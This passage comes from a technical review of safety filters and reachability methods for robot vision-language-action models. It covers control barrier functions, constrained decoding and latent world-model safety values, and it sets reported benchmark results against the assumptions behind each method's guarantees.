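The simulated tests used about 35 random combinations of start and goal per task and compared the planner with a version that had the same constraints but no tubes. When a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, it stayed within the limit in 94% of runs with tubes and 31% without. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, they satisfied the constraints in 100% of runs with tubes and 69% without, although the version with tubes reached the goal slightly less often. In a simpler task with one limited joint angle, both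 versions were always safe. Each step took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to compute, which is slow but allowed the planner to replan as the robot moved.

Nath and colleagues also tested their planner on pushing a T-shaped block into position, which involves making and breaking contact. It succeeded in about half the runs, but without tubes or safety constraints. Their hardware experiment, in which two arms stretched a rope to match a goal image, also had no tubes or safety constraints.

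## Safety filters around vision-language-action models

The methods in the last section leave the robot's movements to a conventional planner. A safety filter instead corrects the commands of a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the safety proof has to cover the filter rather than the network.

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The distance between a gripper and an obstacle is a simple example. The filter should make the safe set forward invariant, which means that a robot that starts inside it never leaves. It does so by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

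$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under the control input $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive rate constant. The condition allows the robot to approach the edge quickly from far away, but does not allow $h$ to decrease at the edge. If the condition holds at every moment, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. A function is a CBF only if, in every state, the robot has some control input that satisfies the condition.

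The filter then looks for the permitted command nearest to the one the VLA proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the robot accepts velocity commands, the condition is linear in $u$, so the problem is a small quadratic program that takes about a millisecond to solve.

Suppose a VLA outputs a command to move the gripper at 0.5 m/s towards an obstacle 0.2 m away. With $h$ as the distance $d$ and $v$ as the speed of approach, the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. For a rate constant of 1 per second, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s. A second later, the distance has fallen to about 0.07 m and the limit to about 0.07 m/s. At the initial distance, the filter would not change a command of 0.1 m/s or any movement parallel to the obstacle's surface. If the obstacle is a person approaching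 at 0.4 m/s, the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d - 0.4$, so at 0.2 m the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or more.

### Allowing for measurement error

If the measured distance may be wrong by 0.05 m, the true distance could be only 0.15 m, and the filter should allow no more than 0.15 m/s. A measurement-robust CBF applies this reasoning in general. It requires the condition to hold for every state that is consistent with the measurement. A common form is

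$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \left(a + b\,\lVert u \rVert\right) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(\hat x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the estimated state. In the example, $a$ is 0.05 m/s and $b$ is zero. The term with $b$ matters when the direction of the obstacle is uncertain too. If a gripper slides along a shelf at 0.5 m/s and the estimate of the shelf's angle is off by 0.1 radians, the gripper may really be approaching the shelf at 0.05 m/s. The faster it moves, the larger this hidden speed becomes.

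The margin limits what the robot can do. At a measured distance of 5 cm, the robot isn't allowed to move any closer, even though the true distance could be 10 cm, so it can't reach into narrow spaces. The method also needs a valid bound on the perception error, which was hard to obtain for the controllers in the last section.

### Filters that correct the finished command

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, which it describes as the first system to integrate control barrier functions into vision-language-action models. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the object in the image, depth measurements locate it in 3D, and AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the measured points. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The barrier function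 is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and the filter can tilt this plane to better separate the two ellipsoids.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 16 manipulation tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path, and each version is run 50 times, for 1,600 runs in total. The VLA π0.5, a successor to π0, avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that the robot knocks over can hide the object it needs. When the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the collision avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9%. Hu and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real arm, but report the outcome only as a video and a description.

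AEGIS locates the obstacle once and treats it as stationary. KNOWS, the system in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tracks every movable object with a segmentation network and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the VLA is reaching for. It identifies that object from one of the VLA's attention heads, which determine how much each region of the image influences the output. If no object stands out clearly, it treats them all as obstacles. Like AEGIS, it protects only the gripper.

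Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start but no updates. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 27% of runs with KNOWS and 71% with the other filter. When obstacles stood still, KNOWS did worse, with collisions in 27% of runs compared with 21% for the other filter, so tracking and guessing the target somewhat reduced protection in scenes that do not need them.

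*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. The filter still fits the hazard's ellipsoid only once, then moves its centre using optical flow, which follows small patches of pixels from one image to the next. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 458 milliseconds for running the detector again. In six test conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. A real SO-101, a small tabletop arm, touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few runs, the true rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

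In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and any object it holds from collisions. They divide the workspace into small cells and use depth sensors to mark each cell as free or occupied. They then turn this map into a smooth barrier function $h$ by solving Poisson's equation, $\nabla^2 h = f$ with $f < 0$, with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, between walls at 0 and $L$ and with $f = -1$, the solution is $h = x(L-x)/2$, which is positive between the walls and zero at each. The method handles any shape without fitting ellipsoids, and it doesn't need to identify any object except the target, which the robot must be allowed to touch.

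The filter checks several hundred points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper grasps an object, the filter also checks points on the object's surface. A map with 1 cm cells throughout takes 262 milliseconds to process, which is far too slow to react to a moving person. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for the workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

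On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS, which Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran under the same conditions. Without the points on the held object, VLPSA's rate fell to 76.7%, so much of its advantage comes from accounting for that object, which the other filters ignore. Wilkinson and colleagues also had a real Franka arm move a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but they report these tests as demonstrations and give no failure rate.

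### Corrections while the network generates its actions

π0.5 produces a sequence of ten actions by flow matching. It begins with random numbers and refines them in about ten steps. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, intervene between these steps. Each time, they predict where the unfinished sequence would take the gripper and require

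$$B_j \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}$$

for every pair of successive positions, where $B_j$ is the remaining clearance at position $j$. With their value of $\gamma = 0.9$, the clearance may shrink by at most 90% from one position to the next. If the sequence breaks this rule, a solver finds the smallest change to all ten actions that restores it, and the network continues refining from the corrected sequence.

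The robot can therefore begin a detour early. A filter that checks only the next command does not react until the obstacle is close, and then has to change the command sharply. The robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed its task in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS without rotation. Task success differed most on long tasks, at 77% against 44% for AEGIS. However, English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras.

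Perception therefore can't have caused the collisions in the remaining 17% of runs. English and colleagues mention that the rest of the arm is unprotected and that their shape model can leave too little clearance. Their distance formula also usually overestimates clearance, because it measures from the obstacle to the point where a straight line to the gripper's centre enters the gripper's ellipsoid, rather than to the closest point on the ellipsoid. With their gripper dimensions, an obstacle centred 8 cm away along the ellipsoid's short axis and 10 cm along its longest axis appears to be 4.7 cm from the gripper's surface when the true distance is 4.0 cm, an error of 0.7 cm against a safety margin of 1 cm.

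A sequence of ten actions at 20 commands per second lasts half a second, in which a person walking at 0.4 m/s covers 20 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore argue for checking individual commands. Their filter treats the VLA's sequence as a path to follow and corrects the arm's movement along it 150 times a second. The two approaches are compatible, because a fast filter could also check actions that were corrected during generation.

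The project page for *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* describes a similar method with tests on a real SO-101 arm. It merges many barriers $h_i$ into one smooth function. The standard formula for this is

$$h = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\ln \sum_{i} e^{-\rho h_i},$$

which never exceeds the smallest $h_i$. Keeping $h$ positive therefore keeps every barrier positive, at the price of some extra clearance. For ten barriers and $\rho = 100$ per metre, the extra clearance is at most 2.3 cm.

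The hazards in these tests were a plane, which kept the gripper off the table, and a sphere in a defined position. The robot avoided them in 15% of trials without a filter, 68% with a filter on the finished command and 100% with the new method. The page reports just over 150 trials across all three conditions. Even if the new method alone had been tested 150 times without a violation, that would show with 95% confidence only that its violation rate is below about 2%.

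The table gives rounded results, and those for KNOWS are averages over task groups. The studies don't all define a collision the same way. SafeLIBERO's original rule counts a run as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre.

| System | Source of obstacle geometry | Protected parts | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | vision-language model, detector and depth, once | gripper | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
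| KNOWS, static obstacles | object tracker, depth and VLA attention | gripper | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | same | gripper | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Multi-link filter, static | as AEGIS, plus optical flow | gripper, wrist, forearm | 83% → 27% | 60% → 60% |
| Multi-link filter, mostly moving | same | gripper, wrist, forearm | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
| VLPSA | occupancy map from the simulator | whole arm and held object | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
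| Constrained flow matching | true positions from the simulator | gripper | 81% → 17% | 51% → 82% |
| Barrier-enhanced flow matching (real arm) | planes and spheres set in advance | gripper | 85% → 0% | 75% → 77% |

### Constrained decoding

Some VLAs and navigation policies produce actions the way a language model produces words, choosing one token at a time from a list with probabilities. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced SafeDec, which applies safety rules to that choice. The designer writes the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the distance to the person is always at least 30 cm" or "the robot reaches the sofa within 60 seconds".

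STL also gives each rule a score. For the rule about distance, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. If the predicted distances are 50, 40 and 35 cm, the score is 5 cm. A negative score means the rule is violated. SafeDec simulates each candidate action with an approximate model of the robot's movement and calculates this score before the policy selects an action.

Hard decoding assigns zero probability to actions that would violate a rule. Suppose a policy gives 60% to driving forward, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right, and driving forward would violate the rule. The policy then turns left 75% of the time and right 25%. Robust decoding instead lowers the probability of actions with poor scores. This keeps more of the policy's preferences, but the policy can still choose an unsafe action unless that action's probability falls to zero. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues tested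 both versions in *SafeDec*, using three pre-trained navigation policies in 200 procedurally generated settings.

The guarantee holds only for the robot that the approximate model describes. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise calls the claim for such methods narrow but strong, since it depends on the encoded rule and the interface to the robot. SafeDec is best suited to rules that must hold at every moment. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) notes that rules that set deadlines or an order of events require reasoning beyond the next action.

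*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies STL at a higher level. A vision-language model translates the instruction into formal rules, and other software enforces and monitors them and reports violations so that the system can replan. On a new benchmark of 49 combinations of tasks and constraints, the system completed the task safely in 80% of cases. A formal rule can be checked, but the robot can still fail to follow it, and the translation can be wrong.

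### What the guarantees assume

Hu and colleagues write that AEGIS enforces "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees", but the robot collided in 31% of their runs. These collisions do not necessarily contradict their theorem, which assumes that the system identifies the obstacle accurately and that its ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

| System | Claim | Main premises | Runs with a collision or violation |
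|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | the gripper never hits the obstacle | correct obstacle, enclosing ellipsoids, exact execution of commands | 31% |
| KNOWS | a practical margin without a formal certificate | – | 27% |
| Multi-link filter | the modelled parts stay safe in an idealised setting | fixed hazard, exact geometry and state, continuous control, a solvable program | 27% |
| VLPSA | the arm and held object never collide | complete map, firm grip, accurate tracking of commands | 9% |
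| Barrier-enhanced flow matching | the action sequence stays permitted during generation | correct barriers, a robot that follows the sequence as predicted | 0% in a small test |
| SafeDec | the simulated movement obeys the rule | correct model of movement, at least one permitted action | not comparable |

The guarantee depends on correct geometry. Before fitting its ellipsoid, AEGIS tries to remove stray measurements by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from their centre. If some of these points belong to the obstacle, the ellipsoid no longer encloses it and the theorem doesn't apply. The effect of an error also depends on the rate constant, which is 10 per second in both AEGIS and the multi-link filter. At this value, a filter doesn't slow a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s until the measured gap is 5 cm. If the measurement is 5 cm too high, the gripper reaches the obstacle before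 the filter slows it. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured errors of 48 to 50 mm in the position of a moving hazard's centre. The ellipsoids are usually larger than the objects they represent, which offsets part of such an error.

The filter's model of the robot must be correct too. A VLA typically commands the gripper's velocity, and a separate controller determines how the joints produce it. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while the gripper follows the same path, so a filter can't fully predict the forearm's motion from the gripper's velocity. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter assumes the smallest joint movement that produces the command, but the simulated controller doesn't always use that movement. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by commanding the joint velocities directly, but their method still requires the motors to follow those commands closely.

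The motors must be strong enough to brake as hard as the filter requires. At a rate constant of 10 per second, a robot approaching an obstacle at 0.5 m/s must start braking at 5 m/s² when the gap is 5 cm. The wheeled base from the tea example brakes at only 1 m/s² and would hit the obstacle at 0.39 m/s. A rate constant of 2 per second would suit that base, because the filter would then start to slow it at 25 cm, but the base would also move more slowly near every obstacle.

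Finally, the filter must run often enough. The proof assumes continuous correction, but a controller at 20 Hz holds each command for 50 milliseconds. With a rate constant of 10 per second, the robot may cover half of the remaining gap before the next command. With a rate constant above 20 per second, a single command could carry it into the obstacle. Moving obstacles add to the problem because Agarwal and Raghunathan's barrier condition has no term for the hazard's speed. A hazard that follows the arm at 50 mm/s, the speed in the benchmark, can push about 5 mm past the barrier before the filter makes the arm retreat equally fast. Network delays also matter, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) combines barriers with VLAs that compute their next actions while the robot is still moving.

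Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception rather than the control logic, and also mention the unprotected parts of the arm. This can be checked against Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments on static scenes, where the robot collided in 31.3% of runs when the filter protected only the gripper. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced this to 25.2%, and giving the filter the exact geometry reduced it to 14.4%. Perception therefore accounted for less than half of the collisions that remained once the wrist and forearm were protected. Some of the rest may involve the upper arm or a held object, and some may come from the control logic, because Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the VLA's original command whenever the quadratic program has no solution.

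Wilkinson and colleagues also had noise-free perception in simulation and still recorded collisions in 9% of runs. They attribute these to obstacles that were never visible to the sensors, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's simplified collision shapes. These shapes can extend beyond an object's visible surface, and touching one can push the arm off its commanded path.

### The case for certifying the filter

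The argument for filters is that their theorems require no assumptions about the VLA. The proposed command appears only in the objective of the quadratic program, so every solution satisfies the constraint regardless of the proposal. A developer can retrain the network, replace it with a larger one or give it a strange instruction without invalidating the proof. With AEGIS, the developer has to verify a quadratic program with a single linear constraint instead of a network with billions of parameters. On this view, filters reduce Kojima and colleagues' question, as applied to foundation models, to a problem that control engineers already know how to solve.

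The main objection is that these filters need the state, which learned networks often supply. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle and a neural detector to locate it. In 6 of 624 runs in one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. KNOWS uses the VLA's own attention to decide which object needs no protection. If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the filter removes that object from its list of obstacles. A proof for KNOWS would therefore have to cover part of the VLA, which filters were supposed to make unnecessary.

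Defenders of filters can reply that perception is easier to check than behaviour. Nobody can list the correct action for every image, but an engineer can measure the error in a distance, and a measurement-robust CBF can then allow for it. Agarwal and Raghunathan list bounds on perception error as a possible extension. Depth sensors also reduce the dependence on learned networks. VLPSA, for example, avoids any occupied cell whether or not it recognises the object. But its hardware version uses a detector to clear the target object and its destination from the map, so a wrong detection could also remove a real obstacle. The reply is convincing for a fixed obstacle in good view, but much less so for a hand that emerges from behind a box. Rules about meaning, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, place further demands on perception.

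The filter may also stop the robot from making progress. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between the gripper and the mug. The VLA outputs a command to move straight ahead, and the nearest permitted command is the same movement at a lower speed. With an initial gap of 20 cm and a rate constant of 1 per second, the gripper comes within a centimetre of the obstacle after three seconds and then barely moves. The next image looks almost the same, so the VLA may repeat its command indefinitely. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), a method that applies CBFs to flow-matching planners, reports a separate "trap rate" for how often paths get stuck in this way.

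Tests on VLAs show similar failures. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's static scenes, the share of runs that avoided the hazard without completing the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. VLPSA had far fewer collisions than AEGIS but completed fewer tasks (55.5% compared with 68.1%). Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA behaves erratically. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the VLA keep trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

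If safety is the only goal, a robot may stall as long as it can rest safely. Filters also improved task success in several of the tests, since collisions often ruin a task. Planning the detour during action generation, as English and colleagues do, appears to reduce stalling, although their robot took longer to finish. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest feeding the corrections back to the VLA so that it can replan. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) includes the limits in the training of flow-matching policies, which could help the network handle corrections. An unfiltered VLA does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task, and none of these measures adds that guarantee.

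Conflicts between constraints are more serious because they can undermine the safety proof. Suppose a person is 10 cm in front of the robot and approaching at 0.4 m/s, with a wall 10 cm behind it. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the barrier for the person requires the robot to retreat at 0.3 m/s or more, while the barrier for the wall permits at most 0.1 m/s. Each barrier is valid on its own, but no speed satisfies both. Motor limits can cause the same problem with a single obstacle if it approaches too fast.

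The filter's designer has to decide what the robot does when no command satisfies all the constraints. KNOWS makes an emergency stop, which is a sensible default for an arm above a table but would not help a humanoid in mid-stride. Agarwal and Raghunathan execute the VLA's original command, which removes the protection when the robot is most likely to need it, and they name safe fallback behaviours as future work. VLPSA prioritises safety over following the VLA's path, but this can't help when the safety constraints conflict with each other or with the arm's speed limits.

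A safety filter's safe set must exclude every state from which the robot can no longer satisfy all constraints within its motor limits, such as being in a narrowing gap between a person and a wall. Engineers can compute such sets by reachability analysis or learn them from data, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

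## Computing safe sets in high dimensions

Most of the filters in the last section measure safety by distance, which works if the robot can change its velocity almost instantly. A vehicle that controls only its brakes can't do this. At any instant, its distance $d$ from a wall shrinks at its current speed $v$ however hard it brakes, so the filter can't immediately enforce a limit on how fast $d$ shrinks by changing the braking command.

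The set to protect must therefore exclude states where a collision has become unavoidable, as well as those where it has already happened. The robot from the section on tubes, which brakes at 1 m/s², needs 12.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, so at that speed it can no longer avoid a collision when it is 10 cm from the wall. Control engineers distinguish the failure set, the states where the damage has already happened, from the unsafe set, which also includes every state from which the robot can no longer prevent it. For this robot, a state is unsafe if $d < v^2/2$.

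### The safety value as a game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the unsafe set for nonlinear dynamics and limited motors. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$ that is negative in the failure set and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the wall. The safety value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x_t)$$

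If $V(x)$ is negative, every policy fails against some disturbance. Engineers calculate $V$ from a recursion over single steps:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

The controller picks $u$ on the assumption that the disturbance $w$ will be the most damaging one for that choice. The current margin caps the result because later success can't undo a failure now. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

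For the vehicle, the solution is $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is the maximum deceleration the floor allows. At $d = 20$ cm and $v = 0.5$ m/s, the value is 7.5 cm on a dry floor with $b = 1$ m/s². If the disturbance can also include a wet floor with $b = 0.5$ m/s², the value is −5 cm, and the same state is unsafe. The solution also supplies a fallback controller, which always applies the $u$ that achieves the maximum, in this case full braking.

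During full braking, $V$ stays constant because the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. The controller can preserve its margin but can't recover lost margin before the vehicle stops, which matters when the model is slightly wrong.

### The cost of a grid

The standard method stores $V$ at the points of a grid and repeats the recursion until the values settle. With 100 points for each state variable, the grid soon becomes too large:

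| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 4 MB |
| 4 | $10^8$ | 400 MB |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 4 TB |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 400 million TB |

At a billion points per second, one pass over the grid for six variables takes about 17 minutes. A solution needs many passes, each testing different control inputs and disturbances at every point. Fang and Chou's practical limit of about ten state variables for nonlinear reachability already assumes more efficient methods than a plain grid. Their tubes reached 75 variables because a tube only covers the surroundings of one planned trajectory, whereas a filter for an unpredictable policy has to cover every state the policy might take the robot to.

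Decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones. If six variables describe two carts on separate rails, two grids of a million points replace one of $10^{12}$. If neither cart affects the other and failure means that either one breaks its limits, the result is exact, and the combined value is the smaller of the two carts' values. If a collision requires the robot to overlap an obstacle both lengthwise and sideways, solving each direction separately is still safe but overcautious. It leaves out of the safe set states where the robot can avoid the obstacle only by staying clear in one direction first and in the other later.

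Decomposition fails if the parts require conflicting values of the same control input. In the last section's example of a robot between a person and a wall, there is a safe speed for each obstacle alone, but no speed is safe for both. Solving the two problems separately and taking the smaller value would miss this conflict.

### Neural approximations and backup policies

A neural network can replace the grid. In 2021, Bansal and Tomlin presented DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the differential equation at sampled states, and tested it on problems with nine and ten state variables. Reinforcement learning instead uses simulated runs to improve its estimate of the value, and some versions train a second network to choose the disturbances. The second network finds damaging disturbances, but nobody knows whether they are the worst ones.

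None of these networks comes with a guarantee. If a network underestimates the vehicle's stopping distance by 10%, the vehicle brakes too late and hits the wall at about a third of its original speed. To prove safety from a learned value, an engineer would have to check that every state the network classifies as safe has a control input that leads to another such state under every disturbance. The check can succeed even if the learned value isn't the true one, but it has to cover a continuum of states, and checking a sample gives only a statistical guarantee.

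Reinforcement learning introduces another error. To make the recursion converge, it usually discounts the future:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

The discounted value is never lower than the true, undiscounted value. For the vehicle 10 cm from the wall, the true value is −2.5 cm. At 50 steps per second, the discounted value is −1.5 cm for $\gamma = 0.99$ but +4 cm for $\gamma = 0.9$, which would make the unsafe state look safe. Designers therefore set the filter's threshold above zero.

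An option that takes less computation is to fix one backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and accept only states from which it works. Testing a state takes one simulated run, however many variables the state has. As with the terminal sets of robust MPC, the robot can stay in this set if the backup ends in a state where the robot can remain at rest. The set may be much smaller than the largest possible safe set, because it excludes states where the robot could swerve but not stop. One run is enough only if the dynamics are known and there are no disturbances. Otherwise, the proof must cover a tube around the backup run.

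### Safety values learned from images

All these methods need a model of the dynamics and a formula for failure. Neither exists for a task such as keeping a bag of sweets from spilling. A latent safety filter learns both from recorded robot data. Like the planner of Nath and colleagues, it uses a world model to predict latent states and a classifier to recognise which of them are failures. Reinforcement learning then computes the safety value entirely from simulated futures.

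*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) first tested this design on a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer around a circular obstacle. The car has just three state variables, so a grid-based method can compute the safe set almost exactly. The image-based controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a safe policy exists. A controller trained the same way but with access to the true state succeeded from 246, so working from images lowered the success rate only slightly.

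A simulated arm lifting a green block from between two red ones illustrated the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set. In one recording, the classifier marked only the last image as a failure, at step 28, where the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In 50 trials, the filter raised task success from 64% to 80% and reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. A filter that limits the estimated probability of a violation did worse. At its stricter setting, blocks still fell in 22% of trials and the robot failed to finish in 70%.

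In a hardware test, a robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills. A policy deliberately trained on bad grasps spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one Skittle each. With so few trials, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The vision model probably represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the learned dynamics no longer applied to them.

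The latent state contained 544 numbers in the block task and 98,304 in the Skittles task, far too many for an exact solution. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because errors can enter through the world model, the classifier and the value. Their recursion also has no opponent and averages over the futures the world model predicts, so even a perfect solution would not be robust in the sense of the game above. They mention that one could instead use the worst of several predictions.

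### When the world model is wrong

World models can wrongly predict safe outcomes in situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a region that never appeared in training. In the predicted images, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger.

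Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict a range of outcomes for the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If all of them predict the same wide range, the outcome is random but familiar, and the disagreement is zero. If each predicts a different narrow range, the situation is probably new. UNISafe treats disagreement above a calibrated threshold as a failure in itself. Because the safety value accounts for future failures, the filter steers the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar states.

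In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. When a real arm replayed 50 Jenga recordings that had ended in a collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the earlier filter.

However, networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that reaches a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Another method raises the filter's threshold when successive safety values are inconsistent. It also failed, because the values were consistent with each other and with the wrong model.

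Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. Let $\hat z_t$ be the predicted latent state and $z_t$ the one inferred from the new image. The error $\lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$ determines a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

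When predictions are accurate, $q$ is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the filter turned the car away in time. The filter was also tested in 480 hardware trials in which an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived late, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

The filter can react only after the world model has made a visible mistake, which is too late if the first mistake is fatal. UNISafe had fewer failures in simulation with mismatched timing or delayed images, but it often left the robot stuck. Cao and Bansal say their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

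### Training a VLA inside a world model

A world model can also improve the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) in a video world model, where it can try unsafe movements without breaking anything. The VLA proposes 16 movement sequences from the same starting image. One network scores how close each predicted sequence comes to completing the task, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. A sequence's risk score is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. Training rewards the sequences that do better than the others in the group, and a penalty weight rises whenever the average risk score exceeds a set limit.

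On SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used for the filters in the last section, the trained VLA completed its task without a collision in 53% of runs, up from 39% before this training. The best competing method did so in 45%. With obstacles in new places, the two succeeded about equally often (49.6% and 49.5%). On real arms, the trained VLA succeeded without contact in 35 of 50 trials, and the best competitor in 18.

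Safe success requires both completing the task and avoiding collisions, and the results look different when collisions are measured alone. Across the 16 tasks with obstacles near the target, the robot collided in an average of 36% of runs before this training and 27% after it, and the training also made the policy more capable. With the same kind of VLA, the AEGIS filter reduced collisions to 19% but made the robot much less capable. It completed only 32% of its tasks, half as many as with *SafeDojo*.

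*SafeDojo* limits an average predicted cost rather than computing a safe set. Brunke and colleagues classify limits on expected cost under the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a method encourages a robot to respect its constraints but doesn't ensure that it does. At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.10, below the budget of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* notes that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

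### From a latent safe set to the real robot

A latent safety value describes the robot's compressed representation of the world, so at least four premises would have to hold before it could support a proof about the robot itself.

**The world model's error has a known bound.** *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Lutkus and colleagues that a barrier function on the latent state keeps the real system safe if it includes a margin proportional to the largest prediction error. If the safety value ignores the error, a margin for one step's error is not enough, so the error has to enter the game as a disturbance. For example, stopping the braking vehicle from 0.5 m/s takes 25 steps at 50 Hz. If it loses 1 mm more distance per step than predicted, it loses an extra 2.5 cm, and new images don't help because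 it is already braking as hard as it can.

Nobody has proved such a bound for the world models described here. UNISafe's calibration limits how often the filter flags familiar situations by mistake, but not how wrong the predictions are. Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds their radius. With their hardware settings, this bound allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 56% of the steps of a ten-second run, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The actual share may be much lower, but a worst-case proof requires the error to stay within the radius at every step.

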